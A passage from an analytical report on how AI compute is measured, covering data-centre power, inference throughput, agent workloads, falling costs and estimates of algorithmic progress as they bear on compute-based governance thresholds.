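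Two American sites also rank differently by power and by compute. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana has 1,037 MW of IT power and compute equivalent to 818,000 H100s, while Stargate Abilene has 824 MW and the equivalent of 1.02 million. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less work per watt than Nvidia's latest chips.

Compute has also grown faster than power. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. Compute per megawatt at the record-holding sites has therefore grown by about 43% a year.

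Images reveal even less about how a site is used. Outsiders know from announced deals that Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceX's own AI division. Images don't show how the three divide the chips, or whether a given chip is training a model or answering users.

### Converting OpenAI's gigawatts

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total capacity over several years in units of power. Epoch AI converted these figures into compute:

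| End of year | Disclosed power (GW) | Estimated H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917,000 |

From 2023 to 2025, power grew 9.5-fold and estimated compute grew 17-fold. Applying the 2023 ratio of compute to power to the 2025 power figure would have given 980,000 H100-equivalents, 44% below Epoch AI's estimate.

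The ratio rises because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI puts the server power for one H100 at 1,275 watts and adds 14% for other IT equipment, for a total of 1,454 watts. One gigawatt can therefore supply about 688,000 H100s. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so a gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.21 million H100-equivalents. A gigawatt of A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100, provides about 340,000. OpenAI's average rose as newer chips made up more of its total.

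Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from its power capacity rather than by counting chips. It assumed that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, shifted by a few months for installation. Because the compute figures are derived from the power figures and this assumed mix, they are not an independent check on either. OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have supplied 1.3 million H100-equivalents if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if they were all GB200s.

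The conversion also depends on what OpenAI meant by its gigawatts. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to IT power and a 10% chance that they include cooling and other overheads. It favours the first reading partly because the second would imply a surprisingly low total for 2025, just over a million H100-equivalents, so its interpretation depends in part on the total it expected.

The estimate from OpenAI's cloud spending is a better check because it does not use power. It is close to the power-based figure for the end of 2025. For the end of 2024, it is 506,000 H100-equivalents, about 30% more than the power-based figure, although its interval of 297,000 to 773,000 includes that figure.

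### Capacity and consumption

A site's capacity in gigawatts is the most power it can draw at one moment. Its consumption, in terawatt-hours (TWh), is the energy it uses over a period. The 99 sites on Epoch AI's list could draw 20.4 GW including cooling, and would use 179 TWh over a year at full load. Such sites typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so 107 to 143 TWh is more realistic.

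Grid connections are an even less reliable guide to electricity consumption. The International Energy Agency (IEA) notes in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that operators often request larger connections than they need at first, then install servers gradually. A utility's list of approved connections can therefore overstate demand for years.

The IEA estimates that data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, equivalent to a constant load of 55 GW and 17% more than the year before. It expects the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity demand. The total is a poor measure of AI because most of these data centres also do ordinary computing, such as storing files and running websites. To separate out AI, the IEA gives growth figures for "AI-focused" data centres, whose consumption rose 50% in 2025. Because this category classifies buildings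 rather than the work done in them, it can miss AI that runs in general-purpose data centres and include other work done at AI sites.

The 50% figure is hard to reconcile with the chip figures. The computing power of the world's AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. If compute per gigawatt rose by a factor of about 1.4, as it did in Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, the power capacity of those chips should have roughly doubled. The IEA's definition of an AI-focused site may explain part of the difference, and so may new sites that were still filling up. A forecaster who inferred the growth of AI compute from the electricity figures would have greatly underestimated it.

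### What a meter reading leaves out

Even an exact record of the electricity that AI chips use would not show how much they produced. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The xPU-athalon*, measured the power that several makes of chip drew while running Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight language model. Inference has two phases. The chip first processes the user's whole input at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer token by token, when it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. Golden and colleagues compared the power in each phase with the chip's rated maximum:

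| Chip | Processing input | Generating tokens | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 75–100% | 50–60% | 20% |
| AMD MI300 | 75–100% | 80% | 20% |
| SambaNova SN-30 | 75–100% | 75% | 40% |
| Cerebras CS-3 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

An H100 that generates tokens continuously at 60% of its rated power uses as much electricity as one that runs at full power half the time and idles at 20% the other half. Second-by-second power patterns can help distinguish such cases, and even training from inference, but an electricity bill records only the total. The Cerebras system draws between 80% and 100% of its rated power whether it is idle or fully loaded, so its bill would hardly change with its workload.

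The comparison between makers is less exact than it appears in the table. Golden and colleagues took the Nvidia and AMD figures from the chips' own sensors, but took the Cerebras and SambaNova figures from the units that supply power to the equipment, which also feed other components. This affects the gaps between makers more than the differences between phases on one maker's chips.

Software also affects how much output a chip produces per unit of electricity. When Golden and colleagues switched off standard optimisations on an H100, each token took up to 2.14 times as long. If the chip drew the same power throughout, its electricity use per token would rise by the same factor.

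### Energy per query

Dividing a service's electricity use by the energy for one query does not give a reliable count of queries, because the energy per query varies too much. According to Epoch AI, a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, or less than 3 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. It also finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, so any published figure is soon out of date.

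The type of task matters even more. Generating video, reasoning through a hard problem or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. The IEA wants technology companies to disclose their energy use more systematically, but an average per query would not be enough unless they also disclosed the mix of tasks behind it.

Suppose 1% of a service's queries turn into agent tasks that each need 1,000 times as much energy as a simple question. The number of queries stays the same, but electricity use rises elevenfold, and the agent tasks account for 91% of it. If the energy needed for every task also falls tenfold that year, electricity use ends up only 10% higher.

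## How much AI output a chip produces

The last factor linking chip sales to AI output is how much a chip produces at full utilisation. The same chips running the same model can generate 40 times as many tokens a second in one kind of work as in another. New chips, better software and better models also change this rate, sometimes without any change in rated FLOP.

### Processing the input and generating the answer

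Inference has two stages, which put different demands on the hardware. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the input and save intermediate results for every token in the key-value cache, so that they don't have to repeat the work later. In the second, called decoding, the model generates its answer, using the cache and adding to it with each token.

Both stages involve arithmetic and moving data. The weights sit in memory next to the processor, which has to fetch them before it can calculate with them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses a simple rule to estimate how long each stage takes:

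**time = the larger of compute time and data-movement time**

Ignoring the shorter time rarely matters much. Often it is so much shorter that including it would hardly change the total. When the two times are similar, the chips can usually fetch data and calculate at once, for example by fetching the weights for the model's next layer while they calculate the current one.

Nvidia sells the GB200 in racks of 72 chips. At peak, a rack performs 720 × 10^15 operations a second on 4-bit numbers and moves 576 terabytes a second from memory, so it can do 1,250 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. A 4-bit weight occupies half a byte and is used in two operations per token. If the rack fetches a weight and uses it for only one token, it does four operations per byte, and its arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time.

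When the rack processes an input of thousands of tokens, it can use each weight it fetches for many tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast it runs. When it generates an answer, the model needs each token before it can start on the next, so the rack has to fetch the weights again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves from memory, is then usually the limit.

### Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell chips

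Epoch AI used this rule to estimate how many tokens the world's GB200s and GB300s could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of these chips by the end of 2025, and they provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Epoch AI required a speed of at least 35 output tokens a second for each user, its rough minimum for acceptable service.

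The estimate starts with a typical request of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter, processing the input takes about 5 × 10^14 operations, which a GB200 rack can do in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones, brings the total to about 1 millisecond. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the rack can fetch them in about 0.9 milliseconds. For a single user, arithmetic and data movement would therefore take about the same time.

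Generating the answer takes 1,000 steps. If the rack fetches all the weights at each step, the fetching alone takes 868 milliseconds in total. Companies therefore process many users' requests together in a batch, so that each fetch of the weights is used for all of them. Each extra user then adds only about half a millisecond of data movement over the whole answer, for reading that user's cache.

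The two stages can also overlap. While the chips wait for data to generate one batch of answers, they can do the arithmetic for the next batch's inputs. The time for a batch is then the larger of its total compute time and its total data-movement time. For a batch of B users, Epoch AI puts this at:

**batch time in milliseconds ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B**

A batch takes 919 milliseconds with 100 users and 1,269 milliseconds with 800, while the rack's output rises from about 109,000 tokens a second to 630,000. The chips are busy throughout in both cases, but with 100 users they generate about a sixth as many tokens a second. A company with few customers could therefore keep its chips running all day and still produce far less than a rival with more customers and the same hardware.

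Above about 870 users, the speed of arithmetic limits output, so a larger batch slows the service for everyone without increasing total output. For inputs of 25,000 tokens, this threshold falls to about 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input's length.

Epoch AI's model also includes speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the predictions that match what it would have produced, so it needs fewer passes and the chips fetch its weights less often. The best versions triple the speed of generation for a given batch size. They don't speed up the input stage, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times. When arithmetic is already the limit, speculative decoding does not increase total output.

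Real chips don't reach these ideal speeds. To correct for this, Epoch AI compared its predictions with measurements from 111 runs on Nvidia chips. The runs used Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same architecture, and came from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests. The data covered the delay before the first token and the time for each later one, across different batch sizes. The predictions fit the measurements best when Epoch AI assumed that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token.

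The 65% applies only while arithmetic limits the chips' speed, so their average utilisation over a day would be lower. The 30% is low partly because it also accounts for the time chips spend passing results to each other, which the model does not calculate separately.

With these corrections, a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second for the typical request. Epoch AI's totals for all 3.4 million chips are in the second column of the table, and the other figures follow from them:

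| Input per 1,000 output tokens | Output tokens per second, all chips | Output tokens per second, per chip | Input and output tokens per second, all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 5,900 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 1,800 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 150 | 65 billion |

Output varies 40-fold on the same chips with the same model, mostly because the chips process 16 times as much input for each answer. Counting input tokens as well as output tokens reduces the variation to less than threefold. The rest comes largely from attention. When the input to a GB200 rack grows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens per request, the time for arithmetic with the weights grows 16-fold, from 0.7 to about 11 milliseconds, and the time for attention arithmetic grows about 256-fold, from roughly 0.3 to roughly 75 milliseconds.

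The totals are less certain than the pattern. Before the corrections, the model overestimated the speed of the measured runs by a factor of five on average, though by less for the fastest ones. Even the largest tests used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figures for whole racks are extrapolated. Epoch AI also applied the same three corrections to every chip, though software may suit some chips better than others.

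### Why agents need a different calculation

The model treats every request as separate, so it describes AI agents poorly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* explains that an agent's later requests often include much of the earlier conversation. Nvidia (2026) reports how quickly these inputs grow in MLPerf Endpoints, a standard benchmark that contains recorded coding and office tasks. Among the 230 longer tasks, the median input rises from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th.

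Companies keep the cache from an agent's earlier requests, so the chips process only the new text. Processing the whole conversation again with each request would make agents extremely expensive to run. If an agent sends 128,000 tokens and the cache covers 95% of them, the chips process only 6,400 new tokens. That is fewer than in Epoch AI's typical short request, although each new token still has to attend to the whole conversation.

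The cached results still take up space and have to reach the processor. For Kimi K2.6, the cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user. SemiAnalysis, which runs InferenceX, describes how companies move caches between chips, or out to slower memory and disks, when conversations become too long to keep in nearby memory. The companies also try to send each new request to the chips that already hold the earlier part of its conversation. An agent's speed therefore depends much more on memory size and speed, and on the links between chips, than a test with separate requests would suggest.

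In Epoch AI's model, long separate requests mainly need arithmetic, because the chips process every input from the beginning. Yet Epoch AI's article describes long-input work such as software engineering as especially dependent on memory, which fits agents with cached conversations better than the separate requests in the model.

### What peak FLOP per second leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips only by their peak arithmetic speed, so they leave out memory and the links between chips. For example, a rack of Nvidia's GB300s performs 50% more 4-bit operations per second than a rack of GB200s but moves data from memory at the same speed. When memory bandwidth is the limit, the newer rack generates tokens no faster for a given batch. It does have about 50% more memory, so it can hold the caches of more users.

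*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Arithmetic can limit an agent when the agent receives new input, memory when it generates tokens, and communication when a model or its cache is spread over many chips.

Using this index, Li found that agent capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year and 8-bit compute 2.6-fold, a ratio of about 1.8. If both rates held for three years, agent capacity would grow 97-fold and compute 18-fold, and an observer who counted only FLOP would underestimate the growth in agent capacity by a factor of 5.5.

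The gap will probably not stay that wide. In May 2026, six months before the index appeared, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI compute was growing by a factor of 3.4 a year and its memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1. It concluded that the number of tokens the world could generate with a given model was growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year, for both short and long inputs. On that estimate, counting FLOP would have captured almost all of that growth.

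The May model covers separate requests and the November figure covers agents, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Agents depend more on memory, which would explain some of the difference. However, in the May estimate, memory bandwidth was growing only 1.2 times as fast as compute. The figure could reach 1.8 only if memory capacity and the links between chips had improved much faster, or if the mix of chips sold had changed since then.

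The gap has also gone the other way. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of AI hardware had been doubling every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth every 4.1 years. Engineers call this long-standing pattern the memory wall. For work limited by memory bandwidth, a FLOP count in that period would have overstated each chip's improvement by about 14% a year. A correction factor of 1.8 may therefore be right for agents in 2026 and badly wrong for other work or other years.

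Memory bandwidth would not be a good universal unit either. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that Epoch AI's tally of it leaves out chips with built-in memory. There is also no one correct way to weigh arithmetic against memory. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), the balance between them varies substantially with the model's architecture and the task, such as answering questions in a chat or operating a computer. Any single index has to assume a typical mix of work, and that mix can change.

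### Measuring output directly

Another approach is to run real tasks on the hardware and count the output. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents, running more at once until the system can no longer respond fast enough. It reports the result as agents per megawatt.

Direct tests can show much larger differences between chips than specifications suggest. Nvidia compared its new Vera Rubin system with the GB300 on agent tasks, using the Kimi K3 model and requiring an average speed of 50 tokens a second for each user. In provisional results, 32 Rubin chips generated 41,414 tokens a second and used about 101 kilowatts. A GB300 system with 48 chips generated 2,210 tokens a second and used 60 kilowatts. The Rubin system produced 11 times as many tokens per kilowatt and 28 times as many per chip.

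Those ratios depend heavily on the required speed, so no single ratio between the two chips would be right for every service. The GB300 system met that speed with only 48 requests at a time, one per chip, while the Rubin system handled 1,024. At a lower speed, the GB300s could have served larger batches and shared each fetch of the weights among more users, so Rubin's advantage would probably have been smaller.

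Better software can increase the output of chips already in use. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes how the company's optimisation system, Maxwell, improved the software that runs the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Nvidia's B200 chips. Peak output was three times that of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. The older B200s also outperformed every comparable GB300 setup with published results. An index of hardware would not show this gain, because the owner of the B200s would not need to buy or replace any chips.

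Direct tests are hard for outsiders to use. Each result applies to one model, one software version and one required speed, and it soon goes out of date. To use it, an analyst would need to know what a data centre runs, which its owner seldom discloses. FLOP per second is a poor guide to output, but analysts can look it up for almost any chip, including those whose owners never take part in a test.

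### The falling cost of a given level of performance

Counting tokens gives equal weight to those from small and large models, although the hardware needed to produce them can differ enormously. Stewart reports Li's estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once if they all used Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's leading models, or 1.9 billion, at least 30 times as many, if they all used the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro.

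To allow for such differences, researchers track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test. Stewart summarises work by Roodman and Emberson, who found that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter over three years. At that rate, the same performance costs about a thirteenth as much after a year.

Better hardware accounts for only a small part of this. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. Dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of nearly 9 a year for everything else, including better models, better software for running them and lower profit margins.

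*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these causes. The researchers collected token prices from the cheapest providers between April 2024 and October 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a test. The token count matters because a reasoning model can be cheaper per token than an older model but cost more overall, since it writes long chains of intermediate steps. The researchers then estimated how fast the cost fell over time for models with the same score.

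On tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, counting only models for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models, the cost fell about half as fast. A programming test gave a similar central estimate, but with just 21 data points the results were also consistent with no progress.

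To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can offer these models, so their prices should stay close to the cost of running them. They divided the fall in these prices by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. They attribute this factor to algorithmic progress, which would mean that each year a given score needs about a third as much computation as the year before.

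The estimate of 3 still depends on the assumption that competition keeps profit margins on open-weight models low and fairly stable. If margins fell during the period, that fall accounts for some of the apparent algorithmic progress.

The rate at which costs fall also depends on the level of performance. Among all the models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31-fold a year, but the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. An analyst who applied an average rate would overestimate the savings on simple tasks and underestimate them on the hardest.

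### Why price is not compute

Even for the same task, price is an unreliable measure of the compute used, partly because profit margins differ. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, costs 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of about 50% on its models, while Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs less than four times as much to run as Kimi, and an analyst who inferred compute from price would overestimate the ratio by a factor of about two.

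The gap between price and running cost may be even larger for some services. *How llm-d makes the most of the hardware you already have* (Hess, 2026) describes how IBM Research and the software company Red Hat ran a 753-billion-parameter open-weight model on H100s. They served thousands of coding agents at once for a fifth to a tenth of what commercial providers charge.

The price of computing performance also varies. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought nearly six times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on H100s or H200s, according to Epoch AI. A company with cheap chips can use more compute than its rivals and still charge less. Prices can rise with no change in the computation, as chip rental rates did in early 2026.

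For an observer who counts chips, the factor of 3 for algorithms is therefore more useful than the 13-fold fall in cost. Multiplying that 3 by the 1.8 from Li's index gives a little over 5 a year, or about 150 over three years, but the two factors may overlap. If the hardware prices that Gundlach and colleagues used reflect only arithmetic speed, their estimate of algorithmic progress already includes some of the gains from better memory. The factors also come from different years and different kinds of work. Algorithmic progress alone would give a 27-fold gain over three years, so the plausible range is wide even before accounting for uncertainty in the factor of 3.

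The extra agent capacity that Li measured comes with new hardware, so an analyst who knows which chips a company bought can account for it. Algorithmic progress also lets a company get more from chips it already owns. An H100 bought in 2023 can run a much better model in 2026, even though the sales records, the power supply and the building have not changed.

Each task may use as much compute as before, or more, even when performance gets cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the tests had stayed level or risen, because developers had moved to larger models that reason for longer.

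## How much compute it takes to train a given capability

Better methods reduce the compute needed to train models as well as to run them. A developer can now match a model from a few years ago with a small fraction of the original training compute, so anyone who infers capability from compute has to know how fast the compute needed is falling. Published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

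### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. If a new method reaches the same test score as an old one with a quarter of the compute, they call this a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Multiplying the compute a developer used by this gain gives the effective compute, which is the amount the old method would have needed to reach the same score. Most estimates also include the effect of better training data, because the usual methods cannot separate it from that of better algorithms.

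The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which showed how well each model predicted text from Wikipedia or from an older English collection, the Penn Treebank. They then fitted a scaling law to the results:

**prediction error = A ÷ (effective parameters)^α + B ÷ (effective training tokens)^β**

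A, B, α and β are constants. A model's effective parameters are its actual parameters multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady rate each year, and its effective tokens are defined the same way. The two growth rates determine how much smaller a model and its training data could become each year without raising the error. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so multiplying the two yearly factors gives the yearly gain in effective compute.

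Ho and colleagues found that the compute required to reach a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the requirement fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. They tested about 90 variants of the formula. Pooling the ten best gave nearly the same central estimate, 7.8 months, but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

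This estimate covers only the period up to 2023 and only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers have since put much more effort into post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and complete tasks. Analysts still use the older rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, uses the 8.4-month figure as one of its four estimates of progress in efficiency.

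### Newer and faster estimates

The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averaged ten tests. At five-point intervals on the index, Scher picked out the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had needed. The slope of a line through these models shows how fast the required compute fell.

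The slopes ranged from about 2-fold a year at a score of 50 to 30,000-fold at a score of 45, with a median of 16-fold. A weighted average on a logarithmic scale gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60.

Leaving out one score level, 45, lowers that average from 57 to about 25. The line for that level begins with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, according to the estimates Scher used. Methods did not improve that much in a week, so the drop mostly reflects how much compute xAI had used.

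Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that two compute-heavy models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were driving the results. Scher repeated the analysis without them and got an average of 44 and the same median of 16, and Shah withdrew that objection. Shah still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the tests, but agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress. Scher, the source of the 60-fold figure, gives a best guess of 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

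Ho reviewed the evidence again in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and guessed that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10-fold a year across all stages of training, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. This range is a personal judgement rather than a statistical result. One of the studies behind it, a 2025 paper by Ho and others, used three methods and got central estimates of 6-fold, 10-fold and 20-fold.

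### Why the estimates differ so much

Researchers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. Scher measured catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because followers know that the result is possible and can train on the leading model's output. It is also easier to measure, because measuring frontier progress directly would require training a model with old methods and today's compute.

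The choice of models matters just as much. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find the smallest training run that reached 15%, after adjusting for guesses, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Over the 26 months from January 2023, the compute this took fell 50-fold among major developers, or about 6-fold a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold, or about 60-fold a year. The paper also estimated that the progress shared by all developers was 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3-fold a year. These rates, from one dataset and one test, span nearly the whole range of published rates.

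Statistical assumptions can also distort the result. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also had the best methods, Ho and colleagues could have attributed too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Ho reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true growth rate could be as low as a ninth of the original estimate.

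Another difficulty is that much of the measured progress may come from data. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, cites as evidence the large sums AI companies spend on data labelling. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the idea by training small models with different combinations of published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together they made it about 15 times as efficient over six years, or 1.57 times per year, much less than the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

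Patel and Han's rate is much lower than 3-fold a year, and they suspect that their models were too small to benefit from many of the newer methods. They also think that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. Their split between data and methods may therefore not hold for the largest training runs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give the most direct evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale. They tried to account for the 22,000-fold total gain that Ho and colleagues had obtained by extending their trend over about a decade. They changed one component at a time in a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency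 by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch to the transformer from an older design called the LSTM, improved it by a factor of only 7.9.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. When they extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, the transformer's advantage grew to 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also helps more at larger scales, adds a factor of 3.7. With the smaller improvements, the total efficiency gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

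If this is right, much of the apparent progress came from using more compute with a design invented in 2017, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. The measured rate of progress also depends on what researchers compare new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when they are compared with LSTMs, but does not grow when they are compared with ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

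The 352-fold figure is extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest models tested had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute at which the figure applies. The study also leaves out post-training and everything after 2023.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another explanation for the pattern: researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because developers were making their runs larger. If compute were limited, researchers might look harder for methods that help small runs, and past experience would then be a poor guide to how much they could find.

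### How fast a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose that a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today, and that this amount falls by a factor of g every year. After t years:

**required compute = 10^26 ÷ g^t**

The requirement reaches 10^25 FLOP when g^t equals 10. Taking logarithms gives the time:

**t = ln 10 ÷ ln g**

| Yearly fall (g) | Source of the rate | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP required after three years |
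|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small models | 5.1 years | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Ho, best guess | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 20 | Scher, best guess | 9 months | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 7 months | 4.6 × 10^20 |

Extending the fastest rates over several years gives implausible results, as the last column shows. One H100 running at 40% of its peak 8-bit speed could perform 4.6 × 10^20 operations in about a week. The evidence gives no reason to expect that a single chip will soon be able to train, in a week, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. Ho and colleagues warned against such extrapolation even at their lower rate, because they had not directly observed a gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data.

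The formula also assumes that g stays the same as training runs shrink. If newer methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, each further tenfold fall in the compute needed could take longer than the last.

The right value of g depends on the purpose of the threshold. Catch-up rates apply if the threshold is meant to cover everyone who can reproduce an existing capability. If it is meant to cover the first model with a new capability, the relevant rate is that of progress at the frontier, which is probably slower and certainly harder to measure.

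Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that a government that bans training above a compute limit has to keep lowering the limit, and that small, unmonitored clusters will eventually be large enough to matter. At 40% of peak 8-bit speed, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 14,500 H100s. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 1,450, and a run of 10^23 takes about 15.

Meanwhile, the compute used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a growing number of training runs, but it also misses more models with the capability it was meant to catch.

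### What the final training run leaves out

A model's reported training compute often covers only the training of its own weights. It can leave out the compute that went into other models it learned from.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. At the same ratio, a model distilled from one trained with 10^26 FLOP would have only 3 × 10^24 FLOP in its own training record. Training a new model on synthetic data written by an existing model can hide compute in the same way.

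The larger model's compute belongs in the total if an analyst wants to know what a developer could build from scratch, but not if the question is how little compute others need to copy a capability, because the larger model already exists. Scher includes distilled models for this reason, while the 2025 paper by Ho and others leaves them out of its main analysis. Developers often do not disclose whether they used distillation, so outsiders would struggle to apply either rule consistently.

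Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the cost of running models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts the 3-fold yearly gain in running efficiency from *The Price of Progress*, but attributes most of it to distillation. If so, the similar 3-fold figure for pre-training has a different cause, and the two figures match by coincidence.

Distillation is less useful for going beyond the best existing model. Ho points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce the best model's capabilities with less compute, but does not let them achieve better capabilities with 10^25 FLOP.

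Developers can also reuse a model by training it further. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, OpenAI's gains came from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. In a hypothetical case, a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. Neither run reaches 10^26, but the finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 in total. If the developer starts from someone else's open-weight model instead, its records cover only the second run.

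An official could require developers to add up the compute used in all these stages, but would have to rely on the developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical way to check whether developers have used distillation or further training to stay below a threshold.

Training compute also leaves out part of what reasoning models use, because they achieve some of their performance by using more compute for each answer. Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. But it cost more to run, so counting only training compute overstates its efficiency.

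### Compute as a way to compare developers

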